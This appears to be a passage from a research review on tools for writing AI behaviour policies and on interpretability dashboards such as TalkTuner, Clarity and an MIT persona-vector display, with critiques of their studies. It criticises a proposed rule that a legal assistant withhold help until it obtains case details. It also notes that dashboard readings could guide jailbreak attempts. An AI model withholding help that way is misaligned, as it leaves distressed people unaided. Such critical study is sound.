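The evaluation involved 22 experts, 12 of them from law, in eight groups of two to four. Each group wrote two sections of a policy, one on guardrails and one on conversational tone. They used PolicyPad for one section and a simpler baseline tool for the other, with 25 minutes to draft each. The researchers varied which tool came first and which section it was used for, so that neither practice nor an easier topic would favour one tool.

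The baseline had the same shared editor and policy-informed model in a side panel, but lacked the built-in scenarios, shared editing of replies, suggested rules and standards for a good rule. The comparison therefore measures what those additions contribute. It can't show how much experts gain from trying rules on a model, because both tools allowed this.

| Measure | PolicyPad | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
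| Policy statements written (worked out from the percentages) | 77 | 55 |
| Statements judged novel | 40 | 10 |
| Share judged novel | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| Peers' rating for covering important considerations (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Peers' agreement with the policy (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |

A statement counted as "novel" if it contained something not already in OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, or a set of principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. Many of the novel statements covered when a model should hand over to a person. One group of lawyers wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions and refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Other novel statements set out procedures, such as telling users early on that the conversation isn't confidential.

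A new rule can still be a bad one. One legal group wanted the model to withhold help if it couldn't obtain essential details such as the date and place of the offence and the current state of the case. That would prevent some careless advice, but it could also leave a frightened person without help when they have just received a court letter they don't understand. When experts scored a policy from another group in their field, their ratings showed no significant difference between the tools, but there were too few raters to establish that the policies were equally good.

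A better test of quality would measure how the rules change the model's replies. The researchers could take scenarios that no group had seen, generate replies with and without each new rule, and ask other experts which reply they would rather a client received, without telling them which reply used the rule.

The novelty count depends on judgement. GPT-4.1 screened the statements with three differently worded prompts, and two members of the research team reviewed only those that passed all three. Before discussion, the two reviewers agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each reviewer had called half the statements novel, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.41 would mean that they agreed on about 70%. They settled most of their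 differences by discussion and counted the two statements they still disagreed on as not novel.

That default is cautious, and a gap of 40 to 10 is too wide for a few borderline cases to explain. But the annotators disagreed mainly about what "novel" meant, and they could have avoided this by agreeing beforehand on a definition with worked examples. A repeat of the study should use outside annotators and hide from them which tool produced each statement. It also needs more groups, because the 132 statements came from only eight, and one talkative group with an unusual idea can add several.

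The most serious doubt is about who wrote the new rules. The experts accepted every rule that PolicyPad suggested. Only PolicyPad made suggestions, so some of the 40 novel statements may have come as much from a language model as from the experts. One expert admitted accepting suggestions that weren't quite right because they prompted other ideas. This is a reasonable way to brainstorm, but the imperfect rule stays in the policy unless somebody revises it.

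Several changes would make acceptance mean more:

- The experts write down their own rule before the tool shows its suggestion.
- The tool marks suggested rules as provisional until someone has found a scenario in which the rule might go wrong and has read the reply.
- The facilitator occasionally slips in a suggestion with a known fault. If the group accepts that too, its other acceptances deserve a second look.

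*Botender* (2025) describes a tool with some of this checking built in, made for online communities that write instructions for a shared chatbot. A language model looks for phrases in a draft that are ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unintended effects on the community. It then writes a test message that might expose the problem, gets the bot's actual reply and discards the case if the reply doesn't show the problem. Users must vote on at least one case before they save an edit, and a change needs three votes in favour before it goes live.

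In an online test with 90 people, most thought that these cases revealed more ways to improve the instructions than ordinary test cases did. Six communities then used the tool for five days, and 59% of their edits responded to a specific case. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot once they saw how dismissive its replies were. These were mostly hobby and student groups who wrote light-hearted rules, so the study doesn't show that clinicians would catch dangerous rules this way. But the method needs few resources, and it lets people object to a specific case as well as to a colleague's wording.

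### Agreement and deference within expert groups

Participants in the PolicyPad sessions tended to agree with one another and seldom challenged a colleague directly. The researchers suggest that participants wanted to appear diplomatic, especially with new collaborators. When three clinicians approve a rule after 25 minutes, the finished policy doesn't show whether all three believe in it or two of them let the first speaker's idea pass.

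Experts who judge separately can disagree a great deal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes and then worked alone. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities and was 0.269 with all of them pooled. Researchers usually want at least 0.40.

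The figure overstates the psychiatrists' disagreement, because it also falls when the replies are similar in quality. On average, their scores were about half a point from their shared mean. The gap was widest for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, at 0.60 points, and narrowest for ADHD, at 0.46.

The psychiatrists' reasons for disagreeing matter more for rule-writing than how far apart their scores were. One of the eight qualities they rated was whether a reply made the limits of an AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they didn't remind the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2.

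Each psychiatrist was in effect applying a different rule. A company could adopt either rule, or use the stricter one only in conversations about serious symptoms, but the average score of 3 doesn't correspond to any rule.

Adding experts makes the average steadier. If one rater has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* raters has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.269, the reliability is 0.53 for three psychiatrists and would be 0.79 for ten. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a similar rise for AI counselling sessions. On four of its five measures, single experts had reliabilities of 0.20 to 0.26, and panels of eight to ten had 0.79 to 0.84. On the fifth, the panel's reliability was only 0.30. A steady average is useful for comparing two models, but the company can't use it to decide which of two opposing rules to write.

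How much experts agree also depends on what they are rating. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. They agreed well on how far a reply soothed the user (0.80), fairly well on how far it reframed the problem (0.69), and much less on how far it endorsed what the user had said (0.40). A company that wants a rule against flattery or false reassurance should expect its experts to disagree about what counts as either.

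The simplest remedy for deference is to have people write before they talk. Working alone, each expert edits the same bad reply and drafts a rule. The facilitator then shows all the versions side by side without names. The Canvil designers followed roughly this order, working alone for 40 minutes before sharing their results. They still learned from one another, and one saw from a colleague's work that the model could produce several recipes at once.

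Two groups can also write the same section independently. Comparisons between the PolicyPad groups revealed disagreements about whether a model may act like a therapist while someone waits for professional care, and whether it should suggest legal steps. The researchers propose further rounds with scenarios built around them. A group that argues about "acting like a therapist" in general may find that it agrees about most actual conversations.

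*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes a less time-consuming arrangement, in which one of three legal experts led the drafting and the others checked the text. They copied the policy files into Word so that they could track who changed what. The drawback is that the others start from the leader's wording, so the leader should collect their separate views before drafting. If the group still holds two positions after discussion, it should record both as alternative rules, with the scenarios on which they differ, and pass them to whoever decides on the release.

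### From a tested instruction to a trained model

A rule that succeeds in the loop has worked only as an instruction to one model. PolicyPad used Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers chose partly because its makers had not trained a detailed policy into it. A company may give the same rule to a different model, or train a model to follow the rule without being shown it. Either step can change the rule's effect, and the effect of training is harder to predict.

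*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses language models to work with written rules at three stages of training. First, one model writes documents that describe the rules in various settings, and the model in training learns from them. Next, a language model answers questions with the rules in view, and the researchers train on the compliant answers with the rules removed. Finally, a judge model scores new answers against the rules, and its scores serve as the reward signal. If clinicians leave "risk of harm" vague, the judge's interpretation of the phrase will shape the trained model, and the clinicians may never see that interpretation.

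In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared using a text as an instruction with using it to train a model. They wrote twelve versions of a description of a moderately risk-averse agent and tested them on two Qwen and two Gemma models. As an instruction, the description worked about equally well on all four. They then trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had the description in its prompt. The Gemma models came close to matching the instructed copy, while the Qwen models improved much less.

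However, when the researchers changed the format of the test, for instance by burying the decision inside a larger piece of work, the best trained Qwen models did better than their instructed copies. Training also made the larger Gemma model too cautious on choices close to the intended limit, and it gave all four models a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which nobody had asked for. The study concerns attitudes to gambles in fairly small models, so its numbers don't carry over to a rule about suicidal users. But it shows that a rule that works in the prompt may not work the same way once it is trained into the model.

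All four models also trained better on statements of character, such as "I am risk-averse", than on procedures beginning with "Whenever". Clinicians naturally write procedures, such as the rule about motivational interviewing and its exception. In *C3AI* (2025), by contrast, principles about behaviour matched human preferences better than principles about traits, and positive wording did better than negative. The two studies measured different things, and neither settles how to phrase a clinical rule. An engineer who rewrites the experts' procedure as a trait to make it easier to train should therefore show them the new text and what the model does with it.

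After training, or after a change of model, the company needs to test again:

- **The original scenarios, without the rule in the prompt.** Experts should compare these replies blind with those of the policy-informed model.
- **Fresh scenarios on the same subject.** The group shaped the rule around the old ones, so success on those proves less.
- **Both sides of every exception.** For the motivational-interviewing rule, that means users in danger and users who only sound as if they might be.
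- **Longer and differently worded conversations.** A user may reveal the risk in the tenth message, or in slang.
- **Behaviour that the rule wasn't meant to change.** A model trained to respond carefully to suicidal users may start to offer crisis lines to people who are merely tired.
- **The whole policy together.** Rules that worked one at a time may conflict.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers a pattern for part of this work. Its test has 678 items covering the 35 articles of a written constitution, which the model doesn't see. Each item describes a situation and four possible actions (guessing would score 25%). One action follows a particular article, and the other three violate it but come with a plausible ethical justification, so a model that picks the nicest-sounding answer will often be wrong.

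Domain experts are well placed to write the tempting wrong answers for multiple-choice tests, because they know the mistakes that well-meaning people make in their field. They also have to read full conversations, since a model that picks the right action from a list of four may not produce it without the list when a user writes in distress.

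## Building a dashboard of the model's internal state

Domain experts can test a rule by reading replies, but replies often don't show what the model has inferred about the user. In 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) reports that the model recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. She could see the model's assumption because Portuguese grammar marks gender, whereas in English she would have seen only the advice to wear a suit.

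A dashboard shows internal readings next to the chat window so that people can see such assumptions in any language. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, TalkTuner, built by a team from Harvard and Google led by Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg. TalkTuner ran on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to today's models. But anyone building a dashboard now faces the same design choices.

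### Which properties to show

TalkTuner shows four properties of the user: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each has two to four categories. The categories for age, for example, are child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) expect the choice of which properties to display to be the most important design decision. They suggest applying the old test for whether to say something aloud: is it true, is it necessary, and is it kind? A coding assistant's estimate of a developer's skill may be accurate, but seeing it will reassure some developers and insult others. They would make safety-related properties more prominent, like a car's low-fuel light. Their example is a reading of whether the system is judging the user negatively.

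A lay viewer will tend to assume that the properties on the screen are the ones that shape the reply. A support manager reviewing a billing assistant with TalkTuner's four properties on display will look for demographic bias and may never ask whether the model is treating a customer with a disputed charge as a fraudster. The review panel should therefore list the properties it wants displayed, based on its behaviour policy and its complaints, before engineers say which ones they can measure. For a health assistant, the list might include whether the model is treating the user as a patient or a clinician.

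Some later dashboards, including those in *Neural Transparency* (2025) and *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), show traits of the model's own behaviour. The next section covers the experiments in both papers. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a demonstration, Assistant Axis, that lets people compare two versions of a chat. In one version, the software caps activations along a direction linked to the model's helpful-assistant manner, to keep the model from drifting into another persona.

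### How TalkTuner takes a reading

The team had few real conversations from users with known details, so it had language models play the users. The rest of the method has three steps:

1. At the end of each synthetic conversation, the software adds the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and records the model's activations at that point.
2. The researchers train a reading probe for each property to sort these activations into the right categories.
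3. In live use, the software adds the same words behind the scenes after each message and displays the probe's result.

The synthetic conversations are the weakest part of this method. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out that the models playing users conveyed most attributes through stereotypes. If the simulated women mostly ask about clothes and the simulated men about cars, a probe can score well by detecting the topic, but it will then classify a woman who asks about cars as a man.

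Better training data for the probes won't remove every stereotyped reading, because some of the stereotypes are in the language model itself. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their own probes only on plain introductions, such as a user giving their age as 16, and on introductions with no personal details, so the probes had no chance to learn about hobbies or food. The researchers then ran 14,000 scripted conversations through three small open models. When users of Google's Gemma 2 mentioned stereotypically Asian interests without giving their race, the probe classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in conversations without such cues.

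In the TalkTuner study, 19 people chatted with a system whose probes had been trained on synthetic users. The probes' readings were 78% accurate after six turns. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The sample is too small to establish the size of that gap, especially since readings from the same person are related, but a company that finds such a gap in its own pilot should investigate before showing the dashboard to anyone else. One possible cause is stereotyping in the training conversations.

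The team's follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports a much better result of 89.5% for predicting the self-reported gender of Reddit commenters. People on Reddit write for one another, often about their own lives, whereas someone asking a chatbot for an exercise plan may reveal very little. A company should measure accuracy on the kind of conversation its dashboard will display.

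Viégas and Wattenberg compare dashboards to fuel gauges and oven thermometers. The comparison explains the purpose well, but it can lead lay viewers to trust a dashboard's reading as they would a thermometer's. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against a known temperature, whereas what a model has inferred about a user can only be checked indirectly, from how the model behaves.

### How to show uncertainty

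TalkTuner shows the model's apparent confidence in each category as a percentage. A probe of this type first computes a score, *s*, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, then converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 2 becomes 88%. The percentage reflects how far the activation lies from the boundary that the probe learned from its training conversations. A viewer who sees "female: 88%" will probably think there is an 88% chance that the user is a woman, or that the model is 88% sure of it, but the formula guarantees neither. If the training conversations contained stronger cues than real ones do, the percentages can be far too high.

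The remedy is to check calibration, which means testing whether readings of about 90% are right about 90% of the time. Suppose a company collects 200 such readings from volunteers who have stated their gender, and 130 are correct. The dashboard should then display 65%, or a sentence such as "readings like this were right about two times in three". The company should also check the readings for men and women separately, because an average can hide a gap like TalkTuner's.

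A good display also needs a way to show that there is nothing to report. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave their probes a "no information" category, which a display with only "female" and "male" lacks. Even with this category, Llama and Gemma still drifted towards treating the user as a child in scripted conversations with no cues about age. A reviewer who saw "child" on the screen would naturally look for the remark that caused it and find none.

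TalkTuner updates its readings as the conversation goes on, and Weaver notes that even "Hi, how are you?" might move the user from one age group to another. Some of this movement will be noise, but people watching the bars may think the model's estimate of the user is steadily improving. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest drawing attention to sudden changes, which is sensible if the display also keeps a history, so reviewers can see whether a change lasted beyond one message.

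### Letting the viewer change the value

TalkTuner also lets users change a reading and see how the next reply differs. To do this, the software multiplies a probe's weights for the chosen category by a fixed number and adds the result to the model's activations at several layers, a technique called steering.

The team trained a second set of probes for this, the control probes, which worked better than the reading probes. Control probes learn from the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model starts its reply, without the added sentence about the user. They probably work better because the model is about to answer an ordinary question from these activations, whereas a reading probe detects what the model can output about the user when prompted to complete a sentence about them.

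To test whether these activations affect replies, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each of the four properties, with answers that could reasonably depend on the property. They generated replies with the property set to different values and checked whether each reply changed in the intended direction. The control probes succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the property. The follow-up extended the work to several open models and found that editing the activations had the same effect as telling the model about the user in words. As the researchers raised the user's presumed socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

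Participants in the TalkTuner study used the controls to look for bias. One had asked for a ten-day trip, and with socioeconomic status set to low, the model planned eight days without mentioning that it had shortened the trip. Any reviewer can spot that fault, but replies vary from run to run, so they should generate perhaps ten itineraries under each setting to find out whether the setting caused it.

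In TalkTuner, a reading and the control next to it come from separate probes, which can point in different directions, even though the layout suggests that both refer to the same thing inside the model. If a reviewer changes the gender setting and the advice changes, that shows that the control affects replies, but the number displayed beforehand may still have been inaccurate.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, found a similar gap between reading a model and controlling it, using a different tool. They trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A version that read a single middle layer could often report what the model had inferred about the user, but it was poor at changing the model's behaviour, and reliable control required all the layers.

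People may also expect a dashboard to have a "don't use this" button. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried something close to one by steering their models towards "no information" when the user hadn't stated a group. The models' answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Steering towards a group that the user had stated worked much better, though at high strengths the answer broke down until it consisted only of the group's name. Before offering any such button, a company has to test what it does to replies as well as to the reading. (A later section compares this kind of control with instructions and training.)

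### Wrong about the user, right about the model

The dashboard might show "child" while a 50-year-old nurse is using the system. If the model is simplifying its answers as it would for a child, the reading is accurate and reveals a fault in the model, though most reviewers would call it a dashboard error. The table sets out the possibilities for this invented user.

| Reading | How the model replies | What is wrong |
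|---|---|---|
| Adult | As to an adult | Nothing |
| Child | As to a child | The model has misjudged the user, and the dashboard reports it correctly |
| Adult | As to a child | The dashboard hides the model's mistake |
| Child | As to an adult | The dashboard raises a false alarm |

In TalkTuner, 78% of the dashboard's readings matched the facts about the participants. That figure can't show whether an error arose because the dashboard misread the model or because the model was wrong about the person. When the dashboard labelled a woman as a man, the model may also have been advising her as a man. To judge the dashboard, researchers need to compare its readings with how the model treats people.

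Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, compared their decoder's output with both users' stated gender and the model's revealed belief, meaning the user attribute that its answers imply. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the dollar exchange rate, an answer in euros suggests that the model is treating them as French. In real conversations with Llama 3.1 8B from people who had stated their gender, the decoder matched the stated gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. Some of its apparent mistakes about users therefore correctly reflected how the model was treating them.

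The same study found that the decoder predicted revealed beliefs better than a probe trained on people's true gender. This is a reason for caution about probes trained in the usual way, including TalkTuner's. Training a probe on the truth rewards it for finding any trace of the truth in the activations, even one that has no effect on the reply. The probe can therefore be accurate about the user but poorly reflect the information the model uses in its reply.

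A case from Anthropic shows why a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a reading just because it is wrong about the user. Early training versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. In the Russian case, its descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user's first language was Russian. This claim was unfounded, since the user had written only in English, but it led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the replies in the original language. The tool can also get details wrong, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions, so the team confirmed its findings by other means.

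Non-technical reviewers can check for themselves what a model assumes about a user. They make several copies of a conversation and end each with a question whose answer would reveal the assumption. To test for gender, for example, they could ask what to wear to a friend's wedding. If the replies consistently recommend men's clothes, the model is treating the user as a man, whatever the dashboard shows.

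A company needs to choose its questions carefully, because some lead the model to make the same assumption about every user. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. They found only two suitable prompts for gender on the smaller Llama model, and none for other attributes. A company should first try its questions on conversations that contain no personal cues.

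Asking the model directly is less useful. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' scripted conversations, questions such as "What is my race?" almost never got the stereotyped group as an answer. Yet when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

### What the screen leaves out

TalkTuner's gender display has no non-binary category. The team included one at first but removed it because the synthetic conversations and the resulting probes confused being non-binary with sexual orientation. Removing it was better than displaying a misleading reading, but a viewer who sees only two categories may conclude that the model has only two, when the limit comes from the data used to build the dashboard. A note on the screen could explain this.

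Showing more properties doesn't solve the problem, as the commercial product Clarity illustrates. Guide Labs released it by invitation in June 2026 as a research preview. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes it as a chatbot with a panel listing the concepts behind each answer. A user who asks about the fauna of Africa sees concepts such as wildlife, can click on a passage to see which concepts contributed to it, and can look up similar passages in the training data. Users can also amplify or suppress a concept with a steering button and compare the replies with and without the change.

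Clarity runs on Steerling-8B, a small model that Guide Labs trained from the outset to pass its predictions through named concepts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that before each prediction, the model rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts: concepts the company specified, concepts the model discovered during training, and a residual containing whatever remains. The prediction is a linear function of this sum, so the software can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed, which a probe added to a finished model can't do.

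The panel can still mislead someone who takes it for the whole explanation. The model has about 33,000 specified concepts and 100,000 discovered ones, according to the company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, and a person can read perhaps ten. If, to use invented numbers, the listed concepts accounted for 40% of a word's score, a line reading "other concepts 45%, unexplained 15%" would show the viewer how much is missing. Guide Labs has the figures to produce such a line. The contributions also explain only the last step of the calculation, not why the earlier layers made "wildlife" strong. Guide Labs calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

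The launch post also contains an example that a review panel should question. Plant and Guo ask Clarity to describe a computer scientist and get a description that assumes a man. After they suppress the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the new description is gender-neutral, and they conclude that the chatbot is now a more trustworthy aid to hiring. But the example shows only that the wording of one description changed, and a model can avoid "he" and still rank women lower. To test for that, the company would submit the same CVs under men's and women's names, with and without the suppression, and compare the scores. A recruiter on the panel could suggest this test without knowing anything about concepts or activations.

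### Discomfort and privacy

Seven of the 19 TalkTuner participants said explicitly that the dashboard made the system more transparent. Others felt watched, and one found "an uncomfortable element" in the thought of an AI analysing them. Another participant preferred being able to see and adjust the readings to having the model make the same inferences out of sight. Both reactions are reasonable, because the dashboard shows inferences the model would make anyway.

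Most participants had scientific or technical backgrounds, so the study doesn't show how clinicians, support staff or customers would react. People who work with data are probably quicker to treat "lower class: 80%" as the output of a fallible classifier than other people, who may take it as a judgement of how they write.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from the users' own chat histories. The users were uncomfortable mainly when an inference seemed to misrepresent them or when its use didn't match what they expected. A dashboard that shows a wrong reading without explaining what the model does with it risks causing discomfort for both reasons. Designers could state the effect next to the reading, for example that the user's presumed age changes how simply the model writes, provided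 they have tested this.

A dashboard also creates a new record. It turns the model's inference about a user's income, which would otherwise exist only briefly among millions of numbers, into a labelled figure that a company can store, sell or act on. Weaver quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that a car dealer's chatbot may form a firm and accurate idea of how much a buyer is ready to spend. A dashboard would let the sales staff see that estimate.

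An internal review panel rarely needs readings on real customers. Reviewers can write conversations for invented users or play the users themselves, which also gives them a known answer to compare with the reading. If they need real conversations, the company can ask customers for consent, limit the readings to the properties under review, and delete them when the review ends.

Another risk of opening a dashboard to the public is that someone trying to make a chatbot say something harmful could watch the readings to see which messages are working. Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge this risk but think the benefits of dashboards in general outweigh it. They take the same view of speedometers, which tempt some drivers to go faster. A company can limit the risk by showing its reviewers all the readings and the public only a few.

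## Testing whether a dashboard improves people's judgement

A dashboard with accurate readings may still not help reviewers judge the model better. They may ignore the display, misread it, or trust it so much that they stop reading the model's replies. A company has to run an experiment to find out whether the dashboard helps, because asking reviewers whether they like it doesn't measure how well they judge.

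### Predictions, a comparison group and decisions

Suppose reviewers have to approve the instructions for a billing assistant and worry that it will agree with customers who are wrong. Each reviewer first predicts how many customers the assistant will agree with, out of 20 who confidently misstate the refund rules. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, then see the dashboard, while the other half see the same screen without the readings. Everyone predicts again, and the company runs the 20 conversations and counts how many customers the assistant agreed with.

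In an invented example, the true count is 9 and a typical reviewer first guesses 3. The reviewer's second guess is 7 with the dashboard, but would be 5 after thinking again without it. The error falls by 4 with the dashboard and by 2 without it, so the dashboard accounts for only half of the improvement. A company that compared only the guesses made before and after using the dashboard would credit it with the whole improvement.

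Better predictions matter only if they lead to better decisions, so the company should also record whether reviewers rewrite the instructions, and whether they approve a sound version and hold back a faulty one. An experiment at the MIT Media Lab shows how far these measures can diverge from satisfaction.

### How the MIT dashboard scores a prompt

In *Neural Transparency*, Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn describe a dashboard for people who write the system prompt for their own chatbot. Before the first message, the dashboard shows how empathetic, sycophantic or toxic the chatbot is likely to be. It covers 16 traits in eight opposing pairs. The chatbot ran on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

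For each quality the researchers computed a persona vector, the difference between the model's average activations when it acts out a trait and when it acts out the opposite. They did this for empathy as follows:

1. Another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts. One prompt called for compassion and genuine care, and its partner told the model to dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. Haiku also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost their job.
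2. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 replies, and the researchers recorded its activations.
3. A third model rated the empathy in each reply from 0 to 100. The researchers discarded replies that didn't match their prompt.
4. They averaged the activations for each side and subtracted the unempathetic average from the empathetic one.

To score a new prompt, the software takes the activation *a* at the prompt's last token and measures how far it extends in the direction of the persona vector *b*:

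*s* = *a*·*b* / ‖*b*‖

To calculate *a*·*b*, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add the results. The length of *b*, written ‖*b*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the empathetic average is (5, 6) and the unempathetic one is (2, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives *b* = (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The table gives scores for three invented prompts.

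| Prompt | *a* | *a*·*b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort the user. | (2, 1) | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 |
| Answer in French. | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 |
| Stick to facts and ignore feelings. | (−1, −3) | −3 − 12 = −15 | −3 |

The French prompt produces a large activation, but it lies at right angles to *b* and so has no effect on the empathy score.

The software then divides each positive score by the highest score the researchers obtained from prompts written to be as empathetic as possible. If that maximum were 4, the first prompt would appear on the screen as 50% empathetic. Like TalkTuner's percentages, this one is easy to misread. It means only that the prompt got half the maximum score, not that the chatbot will be kind half the time.

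To validate the scores, the researchers had Haiku write 25 more prompts for each quality, five at each of five strengths, and checked how closely the scores rose with the strength. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the scores that a straight line accounts for. R² was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The researchers suggest that prompting a model to hallucinate gives less predictable results than prompting it to write formally.

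This check shows that the scores reflect the behaviour requested in a prompt. Nobody compared the scores with the chatbot's replies under those 25 prompts, so we don't know whether they predict how it behaves. This matters especially for sycophancy, because few people ask for a sycophantic chatbot, but they may ask for a supportive one and get sycophancy as a side effect.

### What 80 people predicted and did

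Eighty adults in the United States each wrote a prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support, then predicted its traits on scales from 0 to 10. Next, 42 of them saw the display, while the other 38 saw a list of the traits with definitions. All 80 then chatted with their chatbot for ten minutes, during which they could go back and change the prompt.

The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. (The researchers left out toxicity because none of the prompts activated it.) People generally expected their chatbots to behave better than the scores indicated. They overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest the chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic. The largest error was on seriousness, a more neutral trait, which people greatly underestimated. Still, people weren't just guessing, because higher predictions tended to go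 with higher scores on all 15 traits. For empathy, the correlation was 0.68.

| Average | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 |
| Reached the character they wanted (out of 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (p = .042; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time). The finished chatbots scored similarly in both groups, and the display did not significantly change people's confidence that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet people who had the display rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

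One participant did use the display as intended. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw that the display gave these little weight, and reported, "Then the bot presented false information." This is only one case, and the scores tracked hallucination less well than any other quality.

### Doubts about the MIT results

The figure of 11 out of 15 comes from comparing people's guesses with the persona scores, not with what the chatbots wrote. If someone expects a very empathetic chatbot and the score is middling, you would have to check the replies to know which was right, and the study has no independent ratings of them.

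Part of the gap may come from the scale. The researchers noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. They set the maximum for each trait using prompts of one to five sentences, so that maximum may well have come from a very short prompt. A long, careful prompt would then score lower, and its writer would seem to have expected too much. This can't be the whole explanation, because seriousness scored higher than people expected. The researchers also say that converting the 0-to-10 ratings may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

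The 11 errors also come from only eight ratings, because one mistake can count as two. Someone who places a chatbot too near the honest end of the scale from sycophantic to honest can be marked wrong on both traits.

A more basic problem is that participants made predictions only before the display appeared, so the experiment can't show whether the display made their predictions more accurate. It shows only that they didn't feel better able to predict.

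The trust result is weak. The researchers compared the two groups on ten questionnaire measures. If the groups didn't really differ and the measures were independent, there would still be a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one measure would reach p < .05. The group with the display also reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust over the session didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). Even if the effect is real, it may not be desirable, because judging by the scores, the chatbots were no better and people had no better reason to trust them.

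The negative results need caution too, because the display may have changed people's prompts too slightly for this experiment to detect. Researchers often express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. With 38 people in one group and 42 in the other, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large effect of 0.63, but little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.36.

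The researchers acknowledge that the display was popular but had no effect, and they offer several explanations. Almost any reasonable prompt produces an acceptable emotional-support chatbot, so participants had little reason to revise theirs. A single session gave them little time to learn how the display could help. The display might also have needed a feature that made them stop and think. The researchers believe trust rose because people could see how their prompts affected the model, and they think seeing this supports informed consent even when it gives people no control. The first explanation would be easy to test with a harder task, such as building a chatbot that must comfort people without agreeing with a false belief.

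In MIT's July interview *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn calls the lack of effect on design one of the paper's most interesting findings because it shows that "transparency alone is not enough". The interview also expresses the hope that such displays will become as common as nutrition labels. But Pataranutaporn says participants "incorrectly predicted its personality" on 11 traits, which treats the score as the chatbot's actual personality.

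### The follow-up with 246 people

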